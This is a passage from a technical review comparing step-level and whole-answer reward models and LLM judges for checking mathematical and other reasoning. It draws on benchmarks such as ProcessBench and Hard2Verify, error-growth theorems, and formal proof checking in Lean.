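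In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from each of the three methods. They tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, which has 3,400 maths solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. They also measured best-of-8 performance on seven sets of mostly maths problems.

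| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, but the ranking reverses on best-of-8. The gaps there are small, and all three verifiers did worse than majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 scoring only the final answer. Policies often reach right answers through flawed working, so a verifier that correctly rejects those solutions gets a lower score.

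The best way to combine step scores also depends on the training labels. A verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of eventual success at each step. Its last score therefore already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the last score worked best for these verifiers, while the product and the minimum worked better for verifiers trained on human or model labels.

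Their fix was to keep only the training examples for which Monte Carlo estimation and a language model placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000-solution set, and a verifier trained on those examples matched one trained on all the language model's labels. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on a larger filtered set scored 67.6 on best-of-8, finally beating majority voting.

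### Four designs on the same models

Most comparisons of step and whole-answer scoring also change the underlying model or the training data. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues reduced this confounding by training scalar reward models and generative judges from the same base models, with a whole-answer and a step-level version of each.

For maths, they used base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the human labels of PRM800K. For other subjects, they used the VersaPRM labels on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark that covers 14 domains, from law to engineering. This gave them about 84,000 training solutions to 5,750 questions, plus 2,063 questions for testing. Their main base model for these subjects had 14 billion parameters, and they used two 8-billion-parameter models to check the results. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the sample checks used to train the judges.

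In maths, the results broadly agreed with earlier work. Among the models with scoring heads, step scoring beat whole-answer scoring, and at 1.5 billion parameters the whole-answer version did worse than majority voting. Both generative judges beat both of these models at best-of-N, and the whole-answer judge did slightly better than the step judge.

The advantage of step scoring disappeared on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-16 for solutions from five policies.

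| Policy | Majority vote | Head, whole answer | Head, steps | Judge, whole answer | Judge, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The whole-answer judge scores highest in every row, beating the step judge by 2.2 to 5.6 points. The two heads are never more than a point apart. Lee and colleagues call the step judge uncompetitive, which is fair compared with the whole-answer judge but too harsh compared with the heads. The step judge trails the heads by at most 1.5 points on three policies and beats both on the other two, including the strongest.

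They then tested the same evaluators, without retraining, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), medical exam questions (MedQA) and law exams (LEXam). The whole-answer judge again came first in science. In medicine and law, both judges clearly beat both heads. The whole-answer judge led on SmolLM3's solutions and roughly tied with the step judge on Gemma's. The medical and law tests used only these two policies, because the others did badly even compared with random guessing.

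The judges also needed less training data. When the researchers trained on a single domain instead of all 14, the judges lost little accuracy and sometimes improved, while both heads lost a lot.

### Solutions that recover from an error

Lee and colleagues' first explanation for the weak results of step scoring is the convention of counting every step after an error as wrong. Suppose a solution computes 12 × 15 as 170 in step 3 and adds 20 to get 190 in step 4. In step 5 it corrects the product to 180, and in step 6 it reaches the right answer, 200. The convention counts steps 5 and 6 as wrong, and because training solutions usually end at the first error, the verifier hasn't been trained on successful corrections.

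In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Both step designs were particularly bad at recognizing these answers as right. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the step designs worse at this and the whole-answer designs better, perhaps because the larger step verifiers had learned the convention more thoroughly.

Lee and colleagues tested whether whole-answer evaluators do well on such solutions by memorizing answers and ignoring the working. They replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. Accuracy fell sharply for both whole-answer designs, and more for the larger models, so these evaluators do use the working.

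But a right answer after a wrong step isn't necessarily a recovery, since the error may have been harmless or the policy may have guessed. Zhang and colleagues counted 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, the same 15.3%, and treated them as flawed solutions that a good verifier should catch. A verifier should accept these solutions if only the answer matters, but reject them if someone will rely on the working, as in tutoring or a legal opinion.

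True recoveries may also be less common than reasoning models' long deliberations suggest. *First Try Matters* (2025) separated the steps leading to a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that followed. Training on text with more reflection improved accuracy mainly by making the first answer right more often, rather than by teaching the model to correct itself. This result covers only reflection after a first answer, and corrections in the middle of a solution could be more common.

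Yang and colleagues tested recoveries more directly. They collected two sets of solutions with right final answers. One set had no errors, and in the other the policy made a mistake and then corrected it. They used three open step-level verifiers to judge whether each solution was correct.

| Verifier | No errors | Error, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
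| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Recoveries don't necessarily rule out step scoring altogether, because the size of the drop varies so much. Qwen's verifier, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the filtered labels, still accepts most recoveries.

Yang and colleagues kept scoring each step but changed the labeling rule. Under their rule, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. The six steps in the example would then be labeled right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right. A verifier trained on such labels reached 81.6% accuracy on 500 MATH problems when choosing among 64 candidate solutions per problem, compared with 77.8% for the best earlier verifier.

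New labels are not enough if the user still combines scores with the minimum rule, because the wrong step 3 gives the whole example solution a low score. Yang and colleagues instead used the score of the last step, which can recover once the solution corrects its error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes representing a solution as a graph of claims and their premises. When the policy retracts a claim, that claim leaves the graph, and the verifier judges only what remains. In the example, the verifier would judge only the derivation that uses 180.

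### Errors that grow with length

Scoring each step can lead a verifier to reject long solutions even when they contain no mistakes. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and it rejects any solution with a flagged step. It then accepts a fully correct solution of T steps with probability 0.98^T.

| Correct steps in the solution | Probability of wrongful rejection |
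|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |

The verifier would have to flag only 0.4% of correct steps to keep the rejection rate at 18% for fifty-step solutions. Its errors are not fully independent, because a verifier that wrongly flags a type of argument once will probably flag it again in the same solution. This clustering lowers the rejection rate, but longer solutions still give the verifier more chances to make an error.

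Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let u(t) be the true probability that step t is right given that the earlier steps are, and let û(t) be the verifier's estimate of it. If the score for a solution is the product of the estimates, its error on a log scale is a sum over steps:

Δ = [log û(1) − log u(1)] + … + [log û(T) − log u(T)]

For a step-level verifier with a head, the theorem states that

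E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here the average variance of single-step errors is at least σ². Errors more than k steps apart must be uncorrelated, and nearby errors can offset one another by at most ρ. The theorem assumes that σ² is larger than 2kρ, since otherwise the bound would be trivial. For a step judge that samples its written checks, the sampling adds variance τ², and the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) × T.

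If σ² = 0.04, k = 2 and ρ = 0.005, the expected squared error is at least 0.02 × T. At ten steps, the typical error is at least √0.2, or about 0.45, which puts the score off by a factor of about 1.6. At fifty steps, it is at least 1, a factor of about 2.7.

For whole-answer evaluators, the corresponding theorem limits the squared error to at most the evaluator's variance cap plus its average squared bias, regardless of length. But the researchers assume that the variance cap does not rise with length, without deriving this from how such evaluators work. A whole-answer judge could easily be less reliable when it reads a hundred steps than when it reads five. Much of the contrast between the two theorems therefore comes from their assumptions.

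Two other assumptions limit what the theorems explain. The theorems assume that a correct final answer means every step was correct, which excludes the recoveries discussed above. They also multiply the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the minimum. A large scoring error does not always change the ranking. If all 16 candidates have similar lengths, the length penalty affects them about equally and may not change their order. The error is more likely to matter when candidates differ in length or must meet a fixed pass mark.

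The experiments offer some support. When Lee and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14 or more, both step designs lost much more accuracy on the longer groups than the whole-answer designs did. Across the 14 domains, the step judge's advantage over majority voting tended to be smaller where solutions were longer (correlation −0.61). The step-level head showed almost no correlation (−0.06), and the positive correlations for the whole-answer designs (0.32 and 0.40) could be chance, since there were only 14 domains.

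### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Moving from maths to other subjects also meant replacing human labels with labels from Llama. To isolate the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some step labels in PRM800K and retrained. The head-based step verifier got much worse, while the step judge held up well. Outcome labels avoid this problem on a multiple-choice benchmark, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key.

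Random flips only roughly imitate real label noise, because a model that labels steps repeats the same kinds of mistake. The researchers therefore also relabeled the MMLU-Pro data with a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. At best-of-16 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the step-level head improved from 65.6 to 66.6 and the step judge from 64.3 to 64.8, both still below the whole-answer judge's 70.0. Either the new labels were not much better, or label noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

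Keeping only written checks whose verdicts match the labels creates another problem for the step judge. A whole-answer judge needs just one verdict to match, while a step judge needs every verdict up to the first error to match. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, independently, a correct five-step solution passes this filter 77% of the time and a correct twenty-step solution 36% of the time. The filter therefore removes long solutions from the training data more often than short ones.

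In MMLU-Pro, only 28% of solutions kept at least one usable check for the step judge, compared with 51% for the whole-answer judge. In engineering, where solutions are long, the step judge's figure was 13.5%. The resulting mismatch between training and test solution lengths, measured by Wasserstein distance, was 3.1 for the step judge and 0.5 for the whole-answer judge. This distance is roughly the number of steps the average training solution would have to gain or lose for the two sets of lengths to match. Domains with a larger mismatch also showed smaller gains from the step judge (correlation −0.63).

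Loosening the filter raised the share of surviving solutions from 28% to 45.5% and cut the mismatch by a third, to 2.0. But it raised the step judge's accuracy by only 0.6 points, when the gap to the whole-answer judge had been 5.8. A complete fix might help more, but this experiment gives no strong reason to think the filter is the main cause. Recoveries, long chains and noisy labels also lower the step judge's accuracy, and the experiments don't establish how much each contributes.

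### What each design costs

Lee and colleagues timed all four designs on solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. The last column is the time to score 16 candidates for each of 1,000 questions.

| Design | Seconds per solution | 16,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Head, whole answer | 0.0005 | 8 seconds |
| Head, steps | 0.0005 | 8 seconds |
| Judge, whole answer | 0.0571 | 15 minutes |
| Judge, steps | 0.0306 | 8 minutes |

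A whole-answer judge costs over a hundred times as much to run as a scalar reward head. The step judge is almost twice as fast as the whole-answer judge because it stops at the first error it finds, so it can also miss a later correction. Step-level designs cost more to train, however, because process labels cost far more to produce than outcome labels.

From these results the researchers drew up a selection guide:

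| Situation | Their recommendation |
|---|---|
| Short solutions, clean step labels, little time | Head, steps |
| Long solutions or frequent recoveries | Judge, whole answer; head, whole answer if compute is short |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Judge, whole answer |
| Noisy step labels | Either whole-answer design |
| Strict limits on compute or delay | Either head |
| Little training data | Either judge |

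The guide's advice on mixed subjects has the firmest support, because the whole-answer judge won with every policy on MMLU-Pro. Its preference for a whole-answer head over a step-level head on long solutions has weaker support, because it rests on the results by length and the theorems, while the two heads tied in overall accuracy. Real tasks also fall into several rows of the guide at once. For example, a hospital that wants to check long diagnostic arguments within a second would have to give up either the judge or the time limit.

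### Evidence for keeping step scores

Lee and colleagues compared only some ways of building these evaluators. They trained all of them by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, and updated only small add-on weights instead of the full models. Their largest base model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current judges. None of the evaluators could use tools, and a step verifier that runs code or looks up a statute might avoid many of the false flags that add up over a long solution.

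*StepWiser* uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason about each step before grading it. The training labels come from Monte Carlo continuations and verified final answers. The judge can learn from its own attempts, so it doesn't have to rely on another model's checks, filtered to keep only the successful ones.

Multiple-choice questions also favor whole-answer scoring. With ten options, a policy can reach the right letter through bad reasoning, and both the outcome labels and the best-of-N test count that as a success. A step-level verifier that correctly rejects such a solution gets a lower score. The results could differ on tasks where people need the argument itself.

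Better labels have produced much better step verifiers, at least in maths. Xie and colleagues started with a verifier trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels, which had a ProcessBench F1 score of 30.4. Removing continuations that corrected the step being labelled raised the score to 44.3. They then used the verifier's predictions to revise labels that differed sharply from them, and retrained it over several rounds, which raised the score to 57.4. Its best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5 to 75.9, though majority voting without a verifier reached 75.8.

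Rahman and colleagues reached 67.5 on ProcessBench with a 14-billion-parameter step judge trained on their voted labels. They also trained a policy with rewards from a version of the judge that explains its verdicts. That policy scored 47.4% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained by checking final answers against the answer key. This is the strongest of these results for step-level verification, because the judge was a better training reward than perfect outcome labels. However, the reward was the judge's final verdict on the whole solution, given after it checked the steps, so the result does not cover rewards that use the step verdicts separately.

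At larger scale the two approaches look close on best-of-8 selection. Zhang and colleagues compared 72-billion-parameter models from the same family. The step-level verifier averaged 69.3 and the whole-answer reward model 68.9, though the latter was ahead on four of the seven benchmarks. The step-level verifier was far better at locating errors, with an F1 of 78.3 against 38.9. The two models were trained on different data, so this isn't a controlled test of step scoring.

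These results don't contradict the MMLU-Pro comparison, because they all concern maths or closely related subjects. A whole-answer judge is the better default for picking final answers in law, medicine or a mixture of fields, until someone shows that a step judge with the same base model does better there. Step scoring remains a good choice for maths when reliable step labels are available, and a step-level head is the way to do it with the least compute.

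Some step-level verifiers have also shifted toward scoring the answer instead of the steps. Zhang and colleagues found that for four open verifiers, over 40% of the lowest scores fell on the final step, which usually holds the answer. A user can check for this by counting how often the last step decides the score. If it does for most solutions, the verifier probably offers little that a whole-answer evaluator would not.

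A second check tests whether the verifier rejects correct solutions more often when they are long. The user takes solutions from the actual workload that a person has found correct in every step and sorts them into short, medium and long. The user then scores them all with the intended combining rule and pass mark and counts the rejections in each group. A verifier that rejects 5% of the short solutions and 40% of the long ones is unsafe as a filter for long solutions, even if its average performance is good. Adding a few solutions that make a mistake and then correct it is also useful, once the user has decided whether the task should accept them.

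## Finding the first wrong step in a solution

Tutors, referees and developers debugging an AI agent need to know where a solution fails. An evaluator can reliably reject bad solutions and still be poor at locating their errors. On Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad-level maths, one step-level verifier rejected 78% of flawed solutions but identified the faulty step in only 28%.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes three mistakes an evaluator can make when looking for the first wrong step: it can accept a flawed solution, reject a correct one, or misidentify the first wrong step in a flawed one. The third mistake can mislead people, because someone who checks the identified step and finds nothing wrong may then trust the solution.

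### ProcessBench and its F1 score

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its problems come from four sets, ranging from grade-school maths (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH), and twelve open models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level maths expertise marked the first error in each solution, if any. They counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. They left later steps unmarked because it is debatable whether correct algebra that uses a wrong number from an earlier step counts as right.

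Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same answer, discarding about 30%. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hardest, so the benchmark may overstate how well evaluators do on ordinary work.

Right answers with flawed working are much more common on hard problems. They made up 3.5% of the right answers in GSM8K and 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

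An evaluator gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step, and for a correct solution only if it accepts every step. Let a be its accuracy on flawed solutions and c its accuracy on correct ones. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

The OlympiadBench part has 661 flawed solutions and 339 correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter step-level verifier trained on human labels found the first error in 236 of the flawed solutions and accepted 296 of the correct ones. So a = 0.357, c = 0.873 and

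F1 = (2 × 0.357 × 0.873) / (0.357 + 0.873) = 0.507

Papers usually report this as 50.7. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so an evaluator that accepts every solution, with a = 0 and c = 1, gets an F1 of 0.

Two evaluators with the same F1 can differ greatly in how often they locate errors and how often they accept correct solutions. GPT-4o scored 51.4 on the same solutions, but it located 45.8% of the errors and accepted only 58.4% of the correct solutions. It would therefore wrongly question about 42 of every 100 correct solutions, compared with 13 for the small verifier. Readers comparing F1 scores should also check both rates.

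The usual way to locate the first wrong step is to pick the first one that scores below a threshold. If the steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, this method picks step 3 at a threshold of 0.5 and step 2 at 0.96. At 0.3 it picks no step and accepts the solution. For verifiers without a natural threshold, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it on the harder problems too.

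In the original ProcessBench tests, general-purpose models that wrote out their reasoning did best. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9, while Zhang and colleagues' largest step-level verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached 78.3 in early 2025. Step-level verifiers seem to have improved slowly since then. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its own ProcessBench comparison.

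### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench contains mistakes by models that are now weak, mostly on problems with a short final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether evaluators can find the mistakes of much stronger models than these. It uses 200 responses by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Of these responses, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so an evaluator can't compare the final answer with one it remembers.

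The labels took over 500 hours of human work. Grading a response took 90 minutes on average, and each response went through three rounds of review. The annotators marked every step, and they counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. By this standard, 780 of the 1,860 steps were wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72.

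Pandit and colleagues tested 23 generative judges and six step-level verifiers. The table shows some of the results for locating the first error.

| Evaluator | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.7% | 46.2% | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.3 |
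| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6% | 28.0% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

Qwen's verifier fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The problems, the policies and the grading standard all changed at once, so the results don't show which change lowered the scores most. Still, a ProcessBench score poorly predicts how well a model will check proofs by strong models.

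The score of 37.3 is poor but well above chance. Pandit and colleagues describe it as below random guessing because their baseline assumes a guesser who is right on half of the flawed solutions, but a guesser picking one of about nine steps would do far worse. The comparison with GPT-5 is also rougher than it looks in the table, because Qwen's verifier was apparently run on only part of the benchmark. The generative judges' percentages are consistent with 42 correct and 158 flawed responses, while the verifier's are consistent with only 82 flawed ones.

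Weak judges fail mainly by accepting nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues found that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then used it as a general rule. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS missed both errors, which the annotators had caught.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the location of the error, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Trying both prompts on a few labeled solutions before choosing one takes little effort.

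### More computation and self-checking

Longer reasoning helped on Hard2Verify. The F1 of gpt-oss-120B for judging every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts barely improved on a single one.

A majority vote misses an error that only a few runs notice. In later work, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026, *AdvancedMathBench*) ran their trained verifier eight times and accepted a proof only if every run accepted it. The share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The test had 94 proofs, so the gain is uncertain. The rule suits tasks where missing an error is much worse than an unnecessary review.

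Hard2Verify also reports how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and each other's solutions. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Of the three sets of solutions, it caught the smallest share of errors in its own. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's, so Gemini's errors may be harder to detect. All three models caught Claude's errors most often. Claude accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them.

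Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, models judged more of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but the comparison sets a low bar. A judge that accepts every step is right only on the steps that were solved correctly, so it scores the same on judging as on solving. It only has to catch a few errors to score higher on judging.

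### What smaller models can do

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small models could replace strong judges, which can be expensive. It compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. Each model had to accept or reject whole olympiad proofs that people had graded. The paper measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and flawed proofs, and self-consistency, the share of proofs that got the same verdict in three runs.

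Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in self-consistency was larger, at up to 25 points. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models did, but they rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate.

Naik and colleagues read the flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120B had accepted and found two common failures. The judge sometimes repeated the proof's bad argument and approved it, and sometimes invented the missing argument itself without reporting the gap.

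They then had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for prompts that would prevent these failures. One prompt makes use of the judge's habit of filling gaps by asking it to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs a real repair. For all but a handful of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of twelve prompts led gpt-oss-120B to the right error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the right error in 108. However, GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the "right" errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them.

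These prompts rejected too many correct proofs to serve as judges on their own, so a second search looked for a balanced combination. The chosen combination makes twelve calls using eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one dataset, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Merging the prompts into one long prompt gave about the same results as the ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt twelve times also did worse than the combination.

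A small model with varied prompts is therefore a reasonable choice for accepting or rejecting competition proofs, if twelve calls to it cost less than one call to a frontier model. The researchers scored only the final combination's verdicts, so its results are weaker evidence about how well it finds errors.

### Newer models and harder proofs

Kong and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They chose proofs on which a verifier had given conflicting verdicts when run repeatedly, so the set is harder than a random sample. Each judge gave a verdict and explained it, and a second model compared the explanation with an expert's notes on where and why the proof failed. The second model's assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time.

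| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation of the error was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real mistake. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports a similar case in which GPT-5 rejected a proof over one unjustified clause, even though its output acknowledged that the proof never used that clause.

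Kong and colleagues argue that model-written proofs often contain a minor error before the fatal one, so labelling only the first error may flag a trivial mistake. Their experts separated recoverable errors from fatal ones and recorded the first fatal step. That label is more useful for deciding whether a proof can be saved, though a tutor would find the first error of any kind more useful.

Narrower questions seem to make errors easier to find. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had one component propose possible errors and another judge each one. With gpt-oss-120b, the AUROC was 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging single proposed errors. AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

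*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check them one at a time. On 16 research-level proofs, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that expert referees had reported, compared with 54% when it read the proof whole. About 77% of its objections were right with either method. There were only 24 reported errors, so the modular method found about three more. Published papers were harder for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which missed roughly 40% of the errors that authors had later corrected, even after eight runs.

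There is less evidence outside maths. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a two-stage system looked for the first error in runs by AI agents operating a phone. When the system flagged a step, it was right 90.8% of the time, so a developer could trust its flags. But it found only 50.8% of the errors, so a run with no flags may still contain one.

Users can test an evaluator on their own work by having an expert mark the first error that matters in 50 flawed solutions and confirm that another 50 are correct. They can then count how many correct solutions the evaluator accepts, how many flawed ones it rejects, and how often it identifies the first wrong step in the flawed ones it rejects. With 50 flawed solutions, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is precise enough to detect an evaluator that accepts nearly everything.

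### When a program can check the proof

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so you don't need a learned verifier. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of maths and the rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects it and reports where it is.

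Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 maths papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. A formal check of their arguments would have stopped at that error.

Formal checking has also become practical for far more of maths. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalizing research could take months or years of expert effort, and cited the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. By October, Hales had listed that theorem among the finished formalizations. Legal arguments and diagnoses still have no formal checker.

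The program does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In a faithful version, some point x in the set has f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y. If a translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(x) ≥ f(y)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would not show that the function attains its maximum. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of machine-written formal statements no longer matched the original meaning.

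Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though not the proof. That is enough for checking whether the theorem is true, but not whether a written argument is sound, because a translator can replace a bad step with a good one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that, for AI translators in general, many translations of a proof will pass Lean but only some will preserve its meaning.

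*LeanSide* (2026) measured the problem on students' proofs. Experts judged the system's handling unfaithful for 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the translator had silently fixed a small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, because Lean would not accept the statement otherwise. Translation is therefore least reliable on incorrect steps, which are the ones an error search is meant to find. A person or a second model should compare each translated step with the original before anyone trusts that the written solution has passed.

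## Deciding whether the judge should reason before its verdict

Many language models can judge with or without written reasoning. Choosing between the two is easy to confuse with choosing whether to show the judge the policy's reasoning along with its answer. The judge's own reasoning usually makes pairwise verdicts more accurate, but seeing the policy's reasoning often makes verdicts less accurate, because many judges accept more wrong answers when a fluent argument comes with them.

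### What the judge's own reasoning adds

The cleanest experiments switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models on the original RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy without and with reasoning.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
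|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

Reasoning raised every judge's average score by about 10 points, with gains of 19 to 21 points in maths and code. On safety, the two smaller judges gained almost nothing. The smallest stayed below chance (50%) on both hard chat and safety, so reasoning does not make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

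Other ways of using more compute improved the 4-billion-parameter judge less than reasoning did. Reasoning took 1.8 times the compute of a quick verdict. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 8.2 times the compute and added only 4.5 points, and combining several quick verdicts tripled the compute for less than one point. Providing a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more efficient, adding about 6 points at 1.4 times the compute, not counting the compute used to write the answer.

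Safety was the exception, where the same judge scored 95.3% with a written rubric for each type of safety prompt and no reasoning, against 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the task. Whether a refusal is right depends on a policy, and a judge that hasn't seen it can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on three benchmarks with Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It did little for safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy on them. The quick judge still wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the study compared long reasoning with brief reasoning rather than with none.

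One of their examples shows how longer reasoning can help. The problem depended on how many times 7 divides 50 factorial. There are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. The quick judge preferred a detailed solution that had miscounted the 49. The reasoning judge worked out the answer itself and chose the other solution. On an easy factual question about why Mars looks red, both versions caught the error immediately, so the extra reasoning made no difference.

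The two papers report very different overheads for reasoning, probably mainly because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens that the judge generates, and found that reasoning took about 6 times as many as a quick verdict for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges and 19 times as many for the 1.7-billion one. Jayarao's team counted all computation, including reading the prompt and both responses, and found that reasoning less than doubled it for a 4-billion judge. Generated tokens are the better guide to delay, because a model generates them one after another.

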